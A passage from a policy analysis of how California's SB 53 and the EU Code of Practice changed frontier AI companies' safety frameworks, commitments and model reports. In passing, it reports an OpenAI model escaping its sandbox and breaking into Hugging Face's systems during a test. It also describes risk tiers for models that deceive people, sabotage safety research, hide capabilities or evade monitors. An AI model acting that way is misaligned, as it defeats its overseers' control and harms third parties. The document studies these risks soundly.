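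| Sabotage and loss of control | Opportunities for high-stakes sabotage | Automated research and development in key fields |

Anthropic's December announcement did not mention manipulation, and SB 53 does not cover that risk. The Code does, so Anthropic probably included manipulation in the FCF for the EU. The FCF also has a much lower threshold for harm than the RSP. It uses the California statute's figures, covering incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The RSP reserves "catastrophic risk" for extremes such as existential threats.

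The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety promises, thinks the FCF is a way around the law. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the group, Gallagher calls the FCF much thinner than the RSP and objects that it defines risk tiers without binding mitigations. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the FCF, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to satisfy.

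That criticism may be too harsh on the mitigations. According to the Future of Life Institute, the March version of Anthropic's framework links its capability thresholds to safety arguments that the company must make, and its weapons tiers include required mitigations. But much still depends on Anthropic's judgement. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable "depends on the scale and probability of harm", with no figure for either. Anthropic decides whether a model needs more safeguards using monitoring, automated detection and a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find flaws.

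On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the RSP with a third version, which it describes as "our voluntary framework". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic removed the language implying that it would pause development if it could not keep risks acceptable. Anthropic had said in its December announcement that SB 53 would ensure that companies could not quietly abandon their commitments. It explained the RSP change openly, but SB 53's duty to publish and justify material changes did not apply, because the pause commitment was in the voluntary document.

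The separation limits how far frontier AI laws make best practice binding, because Anthropic's more specific promises are mostly in the voluntary RSP. In the new RSP, Anthropic commits to keep its current package of filters, access controls and security for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons, to publish a risk report every three to six months, and to have a yearly outside review of whether it has followed its main procedures. Breaking these promises would not violate SB 53's duty to follow its framework unless the FCF contained the same promises. The state could still sue if Anthropic made materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, but that is harder to prove than a missed commitment.

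However, the legally required FCF covers nuclear, radiological and cyber risks, which the new version of the voluntary RSP leaves out. Earlier versions of the RSP covered nuclear and radiological risks but listed cyber operations only as a capability under assessment. Anthropic therefore has a legal duty to follow its stated approach to risks that its own statement of best practice omits. SB 53 probably made Anthropic's commitment on those risks, at least, more durable.

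### OpenAI's second document

OpenAI took longer to separate its legally required framework from its voluntary one. In February 2026, the Midas Project treated the voluntary Preparedness Framework as enforceable, accusing OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework's wording (Fortune, 2026). On 28 May, nearly five months after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate Frontier Governance Framework for California and the EU, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

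OpenAI has a good legal reason for a second document. In the Preparedness Framework, "severe harm" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyberattack that caused $5 billion in damage would fall well short of that but count as catastrophic under SB 53. The Preparedness Framework also applies regardless of how much computing power a model used in training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the statutory figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion and applies only to models that the laws cover.

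The new document sets three tiers each for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. In the weapons category, a Tier 2 model can help novices create known biological or chemical threats, and a Tier 3 model can help an expert develop a dangerous new one. The older framework distinguishes its "High" and "Critical" levels in much the same way. The lowest loss-of-control tier covers a model that deceives people only when heavily prompted, and the highest covers a model whose evasion cannot be reliably detected by monitors. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. It sets no tiers for manipulation and argues that monitoring after release works better than testing before it.

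The new framework's main omission is a list of safeguards for each tier. According to the Future of Life Institute, a model that reaches "High" in the Preparedness Framework triggers security controls and safeguards against both misuse and misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions), and "Critical" triggers a halt in development. In the new framework, OpenAI promises only "appropriate" mitigations. It says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it gives no figure for acceptable risk and decides whether a model has reached a threshold by a "holistic judgment" of the evidence. A dispute like the one in February would be harder to bring under the newer text because it contains fewer specific commitments that OpenAI could breach.

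OpenAI did add procedures to its framework. It now considers every six months whether to update the Model Reports for its most capable models, and assesses the framework at least once a year. The framework makes one company responsible for California and another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, for the EU. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk. The framework also describes an incident response plan.

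OpenAI's document has a different legal status in California than in the EU. In California it is the framework itself, so OpenAI's duty to follow its framework does not cover safeguards that the document omits. For the EU, OpenAI calls it a public summary of a fuller document. The AI Office may therefore have risk estimates, measurable tiers and forecasts that the public cannot see. For example, OpenAI says it sets test scores in advance to show when a model may have reached a new tier, but it does not publish those scores.

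### How legal wording became standard text

METR had already released a template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), into the public domain when the companies were writing these documents. It is written as the framework of an imaginary developer, with blanks for the company to fill in. The version of 13 August 2025 drew mainly on the Code. METR updated it on 18 November, seven weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, to cover the California law as well.

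The November version of METR's template has a key showing which passages come from the EU rules, which come from SB 53, and which come from neither, such as examples and best practices. METR had to add little for California, mainly a section on reports about internal use, a changelog and a reference to national and international standards. Most of the template still comes from the Code because the Code contains the detailed requirements. METR warns that it does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels or reflects what METR would recommend without regulations.

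OpenAI's framework defines cyber offence in nearly the same words as the template, including "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". Its reasons for not updating a Model Report closely follow the template's three exceptions to a six-monthly reassessment: the model has not changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer. These matches show that the Code's language has become the standard way to write these passages, but not that OpenAI used the template, since both documents draw on the Code.

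The template's more demanding passages did not spread in the same way:

| Subject | METR's template, November 2025 | OpenAI's framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter tests during development | At set points, including each doubling of effective computing power | "From time to time", at points that "may" include an updated model |
| Outside evaluators | Will get access to the most capable versions, unless the model is similarly safe or safer | "May" provide input |

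Some of the shared language does not seem to come from either law. Anthropic and OpenAI both decide whether to accept a risk by weighing the scale and probability of harm and then reviewing their tiers with "appropriate safety margins". Both define loss of control by a model's autonomy, its ability to deceive and its potential for unsanctioned action. OpenAI published second and may have borrowed from Anthropic, or the two may have had the same advisers. The two leading developers' frameworks became more alike in the passages that commit them to the least.

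### Signatories, a refusal and a partial signature

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Campos expected Meta to look for interpretations of the law that are easy to satisfy, for example by telling people who download its models not to deploy them in the EU, and doubted that the AI Office would accept that.

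| Company | Code of Practice | Earlier framework | Document closest to the new duties | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023 | Frontier Compliance Framework, 19 December 2025; updated March 2026 | Cyber and manipulation tiers; lower bar for harm |
| OpenAI | Signed | Preparedness Framework, version 2, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, 28 May 2026 | Loss-of-control tiers; lower bar for harm; review dates |
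| Google | Signed | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | Version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | A tier for significant but not severe harm |
| Meta | Refused | Frontier AI Framework, version 1.1, July 2025 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, 7 April 2026 | Loss of control; fuller threat scenarios |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | Draft, February 2025 | Risk Management Framework, 20 August 2025; revised June 2026 | A complete framework in place of a draft |
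| Microsoft | Signed | Frontier Governance Framework | Same framework, as listed in December 2025 | No separate legal document on that list |
| Amazon | Signed | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Same framework, as listed in December 2025 | No separate legal document on that list |
| Mistral | Signed | None | None public by June 2026 | None public |

Most of the dates come from the Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence until 3 June 2026. The December 2025 entries for Microsoft and Amazon come from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Microsoft and OpenAI each have a document called the Frontier Governance Framework, but the two are unrelated, and Microsoft's is older.

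Google kept its framework as a single document, the approach that could most directly make a voluntary policy binding. In April 2026, the framework included "tracked capability levels", which sit below the capabilities Google associates with severe harm. This lower tier could help Google address the smaller disasters that SB 53 covers. But Google gives no death or dollar figures for either tier, so it is hard to tell whether the statute prompted Google to add the lower one.

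Meta made the largest visible improvement, although it had refused to sign the Code. Its April 2026 framework added a section on loss of control, which Papadatos had identified as a gap nine months earlier, and describes specific catastrophic outcomes for each risk. For some cyber risks, Meta first gives a model simple challenges, then complex ones if it scores well enough. For loss of control, it checks whether a model has the minimum capabilities for a dangerous scenario, then tests it on realistic tasks and considers how inclined it is to misbehave. These procedures are more specific than anything in OpenAI's legal document. The framework is weaker on chemical and biological risks, for which it publishes no performance thresholds. SB 53 plausibly led Meta to add the loss-of-control section, since the law covers models that evade control, but the Institute's reviewers also noticed a change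 in Meta's attitude to risk after it reshuffled its leadership.

xAI published its first full framework in the same month as the EU duties began, weeks after it signed the safety chapter. It had also promised at Seoul to publish one, and was six months past its own deadline, according to Gallagher. The February draft consisted largely of placeholders. In the August version, xAI set numerical thresholds for biological and chemical risks and for loss of control, which is more than most competitors offered. But it did not say which safeguards would follow if a model crossed them, or who in the company would decide. So xAI produced a real document, but one with serious gaps.

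Microsoft and Amazon provide less evidence of the laws' effects, because both had frameworks before the laws and SB 53 may not have covered their own models at first. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models exceeded the 10^26 threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, though it expected other major laboratories to do so soon.

Mistral, a French company, is the clearest case of a developer that lagged behind others and did not visibly respond to the law. By June 2026, almost a year after the EU duties began, it still had not published the framework it promised at Seoul, and the Future of Life Institute ranked it last of the nine companies. As a signatory, Mistral may have sent a framework to the AI Office without publishing a summary, in which case only the regulator could see any effect.

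Only the Code requires companies to consider manipulation, so their treatment of that risk offers a rough way to separate the Code's influence from that of California's law. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code and now include manipulation in their frameworks. Meta did not sign, and its April 2026 framework has outcomes for cyber, chemical and biological risks and loss of control, but none for manipulation. This suggests that the Code affected which risks companies wrote about. It had less effect on how they measured manipulation, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all call their approach exploratory.

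### Did laggards publish more, and did leaders add substance?

Some companies that had lagged behind published more. Meta's new framework is much fuller than its old one, and xAI replaced a draft with a usable, though incomplete, framework. But the duty does not seem to have led companies that had published nothing to start. By June 2026, five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index had a public framework, and all five had at least a draft before the EU duties began. The other four were Mistral and the Chinese developers Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. SB 53 may not cover all four, which would limit its ability to raise minimum standards across the industry.

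The leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI, mostly broadened the scope of their documents and added procedure. Their legally binding frameworks cover smaller disasters and, on paper, more kinds of risk than their voluntary ones did. This has some value, particularly for the nuclear, radiological and cyber risks that Anthropic dropped from the RSP. But neither company used its legal document to set a stricter public limit on when it would release a model, and both left many of their most specific safeguards in the voluntary one. For this duty, the evidence points more to a change in disclosure than to a change in safety practice, although minimum standards rose somewhat at Meta and, less certainly, at xAI.

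## The duty to keep to a published framework, and the freedom to change it

SB 53 penalises a large frontier developer for breaking its safety framework, but the developer may weaken or delete its commitments if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. The duty's value therefore depends on how precisely companies word their commitments and on whether anyone notices when they change them.

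### What the state can enforce

The enacted text on AGORA requires a large frontier developer to comply with its framework, and separately prohibits it from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it does. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to outside testing of every new model, then releases one without that testing. It has broken the first duty even if it openly admits the omission. If it also announces that it followed its framework in full, it has probably broken the second.

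The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith applies only to the second duty. Lawmakers added the exemption late, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. The text has no similar exemption for failing to comply, so a company that honestly misreads its own framework can still be liable, although its honesty might affect whether the Attorney General sues.

The rules on changing a framework are much looser than those on following it. SB 53 sets no standard for justifying a change and doesn't require an official to approve it. A developer could apparently justify dropping a safeguard by stating, truthfully, that its competitors had dropped it. Zhu points out that the act also leaves "material modification" undefined.

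The 30 days run from the modification, so the public may learn of it late. A developer could weaken a promise on 1 March, release a model under the weaker promise on 5 March and publish the new framework on 31 March. A court might reject this, because the developer must comply with its published framework, but the text does not specify which version applies until the new one is published. Under the EU's Code of Practice, signatories must send the AI Office each update within five business days, with a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed.

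Amending a framework does not undo an earlier breach, so a company that expects to break a promise has a good reason to amend the framework before it releases the model. OpenAI did not amend its framework before a release in February 2026, which led to the first public dispute over whether a company had broken SB 53.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model at that level could help cause significant cyber harm, especially if people automated it or used it at scale.

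According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with High cyber capability. These are meant to stop the model itself from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do, whereas ordinary cyber safeguards stop users from misusing the model. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the special safeguards and had therefore broken a promise that SB 53 made binding.

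OpenAI argued that its framework did not require the safeguards in this case. It called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified in the system card published with the model that the safeguards apply only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI argued that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, based on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

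Critics disputed both steps. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

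The critics probably have the better reading of the wording. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 framework, identified cyber as the only capability category that triggered safeguards against misalignment, which fits the critics' reading better than one with a second condition. But it also said the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because the framework's sections on safeguards generally did not state how much assurance the safeguards had to provide. So even if the clause did apply, OpenAI might have been able to satisfy it with fairly weak measures.

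If the system card's clarification narrowed OpenAI's promise, it was arguably a material modification, and OpenAI had to publish a modified framework and a justification. If it only explained what the promise had always meant, OpenAI didn't have to publish either, but the wording it considers ambiguous remained in the framework. OpenAI seems to have taken the second view. Zhu's list of framework versions, compiled in September 2026, contains no new edition of the Preparedness Framework after a June 2025 upload that corrected punctuation and a duplicated passage.

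SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an ambiguous framework. In contract cases, courts often read an unclear clause against the party that drafted it, and vague drafting would become riskier if a California court did the same with a framework. If the court instead accepted any reasonable reading the company put forward, vague drafting would become safer, and other developers would have good reason to write vaguely too.

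No court appears to have considered the question. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state laws, including those on AI, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, which examined how SB 53 applied to a later OpenAI incident that summer, mentions no action over GPT-5.3-Codex. The omission is weak evidence that the office took no action, since it can investigate in private.

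The dispute still shows how little SB 53 requires. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because a company need only adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and change it when necessary. The dispute also shows that specific promises make a developer easier to accuse of a violation, since the Midas Project could make its case only because OpenAI had tied particular safeguards to a particular capability level.

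### Measuring unannounced changes

If companies can change their promises freely, outsiders need to be able to see the changes. Zhu, a researcher at the University of Oxford, measured how well companies' own explanations reveal them. Zhu collected 43 versions of the frameworks from the twelve developers that had published one, along with changelogs and announcements. Zhu traced twelve revisions commitment by commitment, which produced 710 entries.

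Zhu defines a commitment as any statement that binds the company to a practice, however weakly ("we must", "we may"). Zhu located each commitment from the older version in the newer one, then looked for new commitments. A change is material if it affects a commitment's scope, its threshold, who carries it out, how firmly it binds, what the company discloses, or what follows from a test result. Rewording a sentence without changing its force does not count.

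Zhu then asked whether somebody who read only the company's explanation would learn of each material change and its direction. There are three possible answers. In this imaginary revision, a company makes five material changes:

| Change to the framework | What the company tells readers | Code |
|---|---|---|
| The danger threshold on a biology test rises from 50 to 60 | "We raised the biology threshold" | Announced |
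| The board must now approve the riskiest releases | "We added board approval" | Announced |
| Cyber tests become yearly instead of quarterly | "We updated the cyber testing schedule" | Partly announced |
| The company will publish fewer test results | "We revised the section on publication" | Partly announced |
| Outside review of safeguards becomes optional | Nothing | Silent |

The strict rate treats partly announced changes as silent, and the lenient rate does not:

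strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes = (1 + 2) / 5 = 60%

lenient rate = silent / all material changes = 1 / 5 = 20%.

Eight of the twelve real revisions came with an explanation. They contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and another 134 were only partly announced. A reader who relied on the companies' explanations would therefore miss the substance or direction of 64% of the changes, which is the strict rate. The lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, was 30%. Anyone can find the silent changes by comparing the two texts, and Zhu draws no conclusion about motive.

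Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the 306 changes to existing commitments weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The share falls to about 48% if 173 entirely new commitments are also counted. A count cannot show whether the new commitments make up for those that were weakened or removed.

Companies were also less open about weakening promises than about strengthening them. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were almost the same, at 33% and 30%. Companies mentioned the subject of a promise about as often whether they had weakened or strengthened it, but they were less likely to say how it had changed when they had weakened it.

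Anthropic's Claude, a language model, did most of the coding, and the reliability of these numbers depends on that coding. After Claude's first pass, Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and spot-checked 45 of the others. Three fresh runs of the same model differed from the results on 249 entries, which Zhu examined again. This second review lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30% but the strict rate only from 67% to 64%, so the strict rate is much more robust.

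Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty entries. They agreed well with Zhu on whether a commitment had become weaker, but less well on whether the company had announced the change. Their agreement scores on the second question were 0.59 and 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Their strict rates for the sample, 52% and 55%, were still close to Zhu's 58%. Zhu was the only human coder and also wrote the rules, so a systematic bias in the rules could have gone undetected.

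Two features of the method raise the headline figure. First, it excludes five revisions for which Anthropic published a redline, a copy of the document with every change marked. Those revisions would score zero, because a redline counts as announcing everything. Second, if a company makes six related changes in one section and describes them in one vague sentence, the method counts six partly announced changes. When Zhu counted sections instead of commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

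### Which revisions came after the laws

Six of the twelve revisions postdate 1 January 2026, when SB 53 took effect:

| Company and date of revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Anthropic (Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0), 24 February | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Meta, 7 April | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
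| Google DeepMind, 17 April | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| xAI, 30 June | 24 | 10 | 10 | No explanation found |
| Naver, 7 July | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |

Naver is a South Korean internet company. Its row overstates the additions, because Zhu had only a summary of its earlier framework in English.

Companies did not become more open about changes after SB 53 required them to justify material ones. The strict rate was 60% for the three earlier revisions with an explanation and 67% for the five later ones, while the lenient rate rose from 23% to 35%. But the two groups contain different companies, with OpenAI only in the earlier one and Meta, Microsoft and Naver only in the later one. The study therefore does not show, and Zhu does not claim, that SB 53 made companies less open or caused them to weaken their promises.

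The study is even less informative about the EU because it includes too few revisions from before 2 August 2025, when the EU duties began, to provide a baseline. Only three of the twelve revisions came earlier, and one of those was a ten-day update by xAI with a single material change.

### What companies changed in 2026, and the reasons they gave

Microsoft provides the most direct evidence that a law led a company to do less, though the commitment involved is small. Its original framework promised a discussion every six months about how to improve the document. The February 2026 version promises one at least every twelve months, the minimum frequency that both SB 53 and the Code set for reviewing a framework. Microsoft explained in its changelog that it was adjusting the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations", but did not mention that the discussions would be less frequent.

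Meta's most striking change was to allow the release of models that reach its "high" risk threshold, provided that mitigations are in place. The old framework prohibited releasing such models, and Meta announced the change plainly in its changelog. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the old framework already envisaged measures to bring the risk down to "moderate". The new one still bars a high-risk model from release unless Meta has strong additional evidence that its safeguards can withstand attack and reduce the risk to moderate or below.

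Google DeepMind and Meta were the only companies that strengthened more existing commitments in 2026 than they weakened. Google DeepMind announced eight of its ten strengthenings but did not fully announce any of its six weakenings. These numbers are small, but they fit the general pattern.

xAI has never published an explanation of a revision, as far as Zhu could find. It issued a new version on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, and made few changes to its existing commitments. The June 2026 version was a much larger revision. In December, xAI had promised to deploy a system only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. In June it replaced this with unquantified "systemic risk acceptance criteria" that include a margin of security. The old limit was very generous, so the loss to safety may be slight. Still, outsiders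 could have checked a number, and they cannot check the new wording, which uses the EU's term for these risks. This is what one would expect to see if legal language were displacing more precise commitments.

If SB 53 covers xAI's framework and the June revision was material, xAI had to publish a justification by 30 July. Zhu's September study found none. This does not prove a breach, because Zhu's test of materiality applies to single commitments, while the statute's test applies to the framework as a whole. With 44 material changes, though, it would be hard to argue that the framework was not materially modified.

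#### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic made the largest revision in the study when it replaced version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) with version 3.0. Under the old policy, if a model in development became as capable as one that required the stricter security standard, Anthropic would pause training until that standard was in place. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay development only while it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The promise lapses if Anthropic believes it no longer has a significant lead.

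At the same time, Anthropic also dropped its promises to delete model weights in certain security situations and to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Regular risk reports replaced a rule that required it to reassess a model fully after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training effort that accounts for better algorithms) or after six months of accumulated improvements.

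Anthropic said that it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments", and that some risks needed action by the whole industry. Its explanation was more than 14,000 words long, by far the longest in the study, yet 58 of the 86 material changes were unannounced or only partly announced. For example, Anthropic did not mention that it had removed the list of capabilities. Across the eight revisions, the length of an explanation was only weakly related to how much it revealed. Explanations with more separate items tended to reveal more, though eight cases are too few to establish this firmly.

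SB 53 does not very convincingly explain why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, which was in the voluntary RSP and not in the Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF) that Anthropic uses to comply with the law. Anthropic had also softened the commitment once before, in October 2024, more than a year before SB 53 took effect. The 2023 RSP committed it to pause training or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic replaced this, without announcing the change, with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels".

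Anthropic removed its voluntary commitments on security audits from the RSP. The FCF covers the same subject in less detail, but the state can enforce it. In the old policy, Anthropic expected independent testing by renowned experts and audits of a sample of its controls. In the FCF, it states more generally that it regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed.

#### Anthropic's compliance framework

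Anthropic has revised the legally binding FCF three times since first publishing it. The changelog in the July 2026 version, which Zhu reproduces, lists the reasons.

| Version | Date | Anthropic's account of the changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 December 2025 | First version |
| 1.1 | 2 March 2026 | Revised tiers for all four risks to fit evolving threat models; first tiers for manipulation |
| 1.2 | 8 June 2026 | Revised thresholds for automated research and for novel chemical and biological weapons, to fit the threats better |
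| 2 | 24 July 2026 | Revised the automated research threshold again, to match version 3.4 of the RSP |

The changelog does more than SB 53 requires, since the law calls for a justification but not a list of changes. However, a reader cannot tell from these entries whether Anthropic raised or lowered any threshold. Comparing the versions would show this, but by the time Zhu looked for the first three, Anthropic had removed them from the website where it hosts the document. SB 53 requires a company to publish the modified framework but does not explicitly require it to keep the old one available.

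Anthropic has shown changes to its voluntary policy, the RSP, more fully than changes to the framework that the law covers. It published redlines for all four revisions of the RSP between April and July 2026. Zhu found that the first redline marked all five material changes, while the changelog entries published with it omitted or only partly announced two of them.

The July entry also suggests that Anthropic changes its voluntary RSP first and then updates the binding framework to match. It changed the RSP on 8 July and brought the framework into line sixteen days later, although one might have expected a law that made promises binding to slow such changes.

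#### OpenAI's planned rewrite

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework. In July it had disclosed that its models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. On 7 August it had reported, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level, for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the framework dated from 2023, and that OpenAI described the new measures as part of a general tightening of standards and not simply a response to the breach.

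OpenAI's stated reason was that the old framework no longer covered enough. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it said that more capable models also create risks while the company is still training and testing them. It wanted a framework that brought monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

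OpenAI changed its practices before it changed its published framework. It paused some training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold and required monitoring for more of its research. According to *Path to Astra*, it was still applying the existing framework on 1 September, when it concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. On 28 September it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices" (*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*).

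The rewrite therefore does not fit the idea that companies stop changing their practices once the law makes their promises binding. But OpenAI could later relax the stricter rules without having to justify the change, unless it copies them into its Frontier Governance Framework, the document it uses to comply with SB 53.

### Does a binding promise lead companies to promise less?

The argument for this view is that precise wording carries legal risk, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex gave every developer's lawyers an example. Microsoft's longer review interval and xAI's missing number also support it, as does Anthropic's and OpenAI's decision to keep their more specific promises in documents the law doesn't cover.

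However, companies were weakening their promises well before SB 53. When OpenAI revised the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, 30 of its 32 changes to existing commitments weakened them, the highest share of any revision with more than one such change. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones. Google DeepMind added a related provision on 22 September 2025, a week before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. It allowed the company to consider how much risk its model would add to the risk competitors' models already posed.

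Competition explains these clauses better than legal risk does, and it fits the reason Anthropic gave for RSP 3.0. KQED reported in July that the Future of Life Institute had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development. SB 53 may have added to the pressure to drop such promises, but companies had strong commercial reasons to do so anyway.

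The freedom to amend also limits the legal incentive to promise less at the outset, if a company can easily promise less later. The danger is a breach that the company does not foresee in time to amend its framework, for example because a model turns out to be more capable than expected just before its release. This suggests that the law would discourage automatic triggers and numerical limits more than general commitments to test models or consult outsiders. The changes at xAI fit that prediction. But Google DeepMind removed the number from its threshold for AI research before SB 53 became law, so fear of the statute explains such changes at most in part.

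Supporters of the law can reply that companies would have weakened their frameworks anyway and must now do so in public. This is partly right, because SB 53 requires companies to keep the current text of every binding framework public and to give the public a reason for each material change. A company that gives a false reason may also violate the ban on misleading statements.

But the law has done less than one might hope to make these changes visible. Most companies with a framework already explained their revisions voluntarily. xAI did not, and apparently still does not. For the others, the duty to justify a change does not require them to identify each commitment they changed. A company that has raised its thresholds can truthfully write that it has "updated its thresholds to reflect new evidence" without saying that it raised them.

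Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens a promise. A redline would show the edits, but not which ones matter or whether they weaken a promise. Companies would also need to keep old versions online so that readers could check the list. In the EU, the AI Office could make such comparisons for signatories of the Code without a new law, because it already receives each update. In California, anyone who wants to know what a company has stopped promising must save a copy of the framework before it changes.

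## Safety reports on each new model

A safety framework covers a developer's models in general, so readers need the safety report for a particular model to see whether the developer followed the framework for it. Leading developers mostly published these reports, in the form of system cards, before any law required them. The new duties will therefore probably have the most effect on companies that published them late or not at all.

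### What developers must write, and who reads it

Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a developer must publish its transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A large frontier developer must also summarise its risk assessments and any other steps it took to follow its framework for that model. A system card can satisfy the duty, so a company that already publishes thorough cards need not write anything new or mention the law.

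Developers have a good deal of discretion over these reports. Each developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a model has changed enough to need a new report. The statute also requires only summaries. A company that redacts a passage must describe and justify the redaction where it safely can, but it has no such duty if it writes a short summary that omits the same detail.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires a much more demanding Model Report. A signatory must justify its judgement that the model's risks are acceptable, state what conditions would make that justification fail, and explain how it reached the decision to proceed. It must also include the model's system prompt (the instructions the model receives before any user input) and a general description of how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

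| | SB 53 transparency report | Code of Practice Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | The public | The AI Office; the public gets a summary only if that is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk |
| Deadline | At or before deployment | By the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts the signatory's good faith and has an interim report |
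| Test evidence | Summaries of assessments and results | All results relevant to systemic risk, the methods, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation |
| Outside evaluators | The extent to which they took part | Their available reports, subject to confidentiality, or a justification for using none |
| What the developer may withhold | Trade secrets and material sensitive for cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or that another law protects | Nothing, unless national security law requires it; the public summary may omit commercial secrets |
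| Updates | A new report for a substantially modified model | When something materially undermines the justification, and usually every six months for the most capable models |

Suppose a developer's model scores 62 on a virology test with a danger threshold of 70. In California, the developer could arguably report only that it tested the model's knowledge of virology with help from an outside firm and that the model stayed below the threshold. The EU's AI Office would get the score, any human scores for comparison, sample answers and the reasons why a margin of eight points is enough. An expert could use the EU report, but not the Californian one, to argue that the margin is too small.

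Under the Code, a signatory does not have to publish even a summary of its EU report if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that meets the Code's criteria.

### xAI: from no report to a report on release day

xAI had one of the worst records on safety reporting before the duties began. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* found that it shared no information about the risks of its models or the steps it took to mitigate them. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, and that although other leading laboratories had drawn criticism for delays, xAI appeared to have skipped the report entirely. The company said that it had run internal evaluations but gave no details. It did later publish a card for Grok 4, which it mentions in its later documents.

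On 30 December 2025, xAI, which now trades as SpaceXAI, stated in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) that the framework complied with SB 53. Its 2026 model cards show how it then reported on individual models. The release dates below for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 come from Axios' *Scoop* (2026) and SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026).

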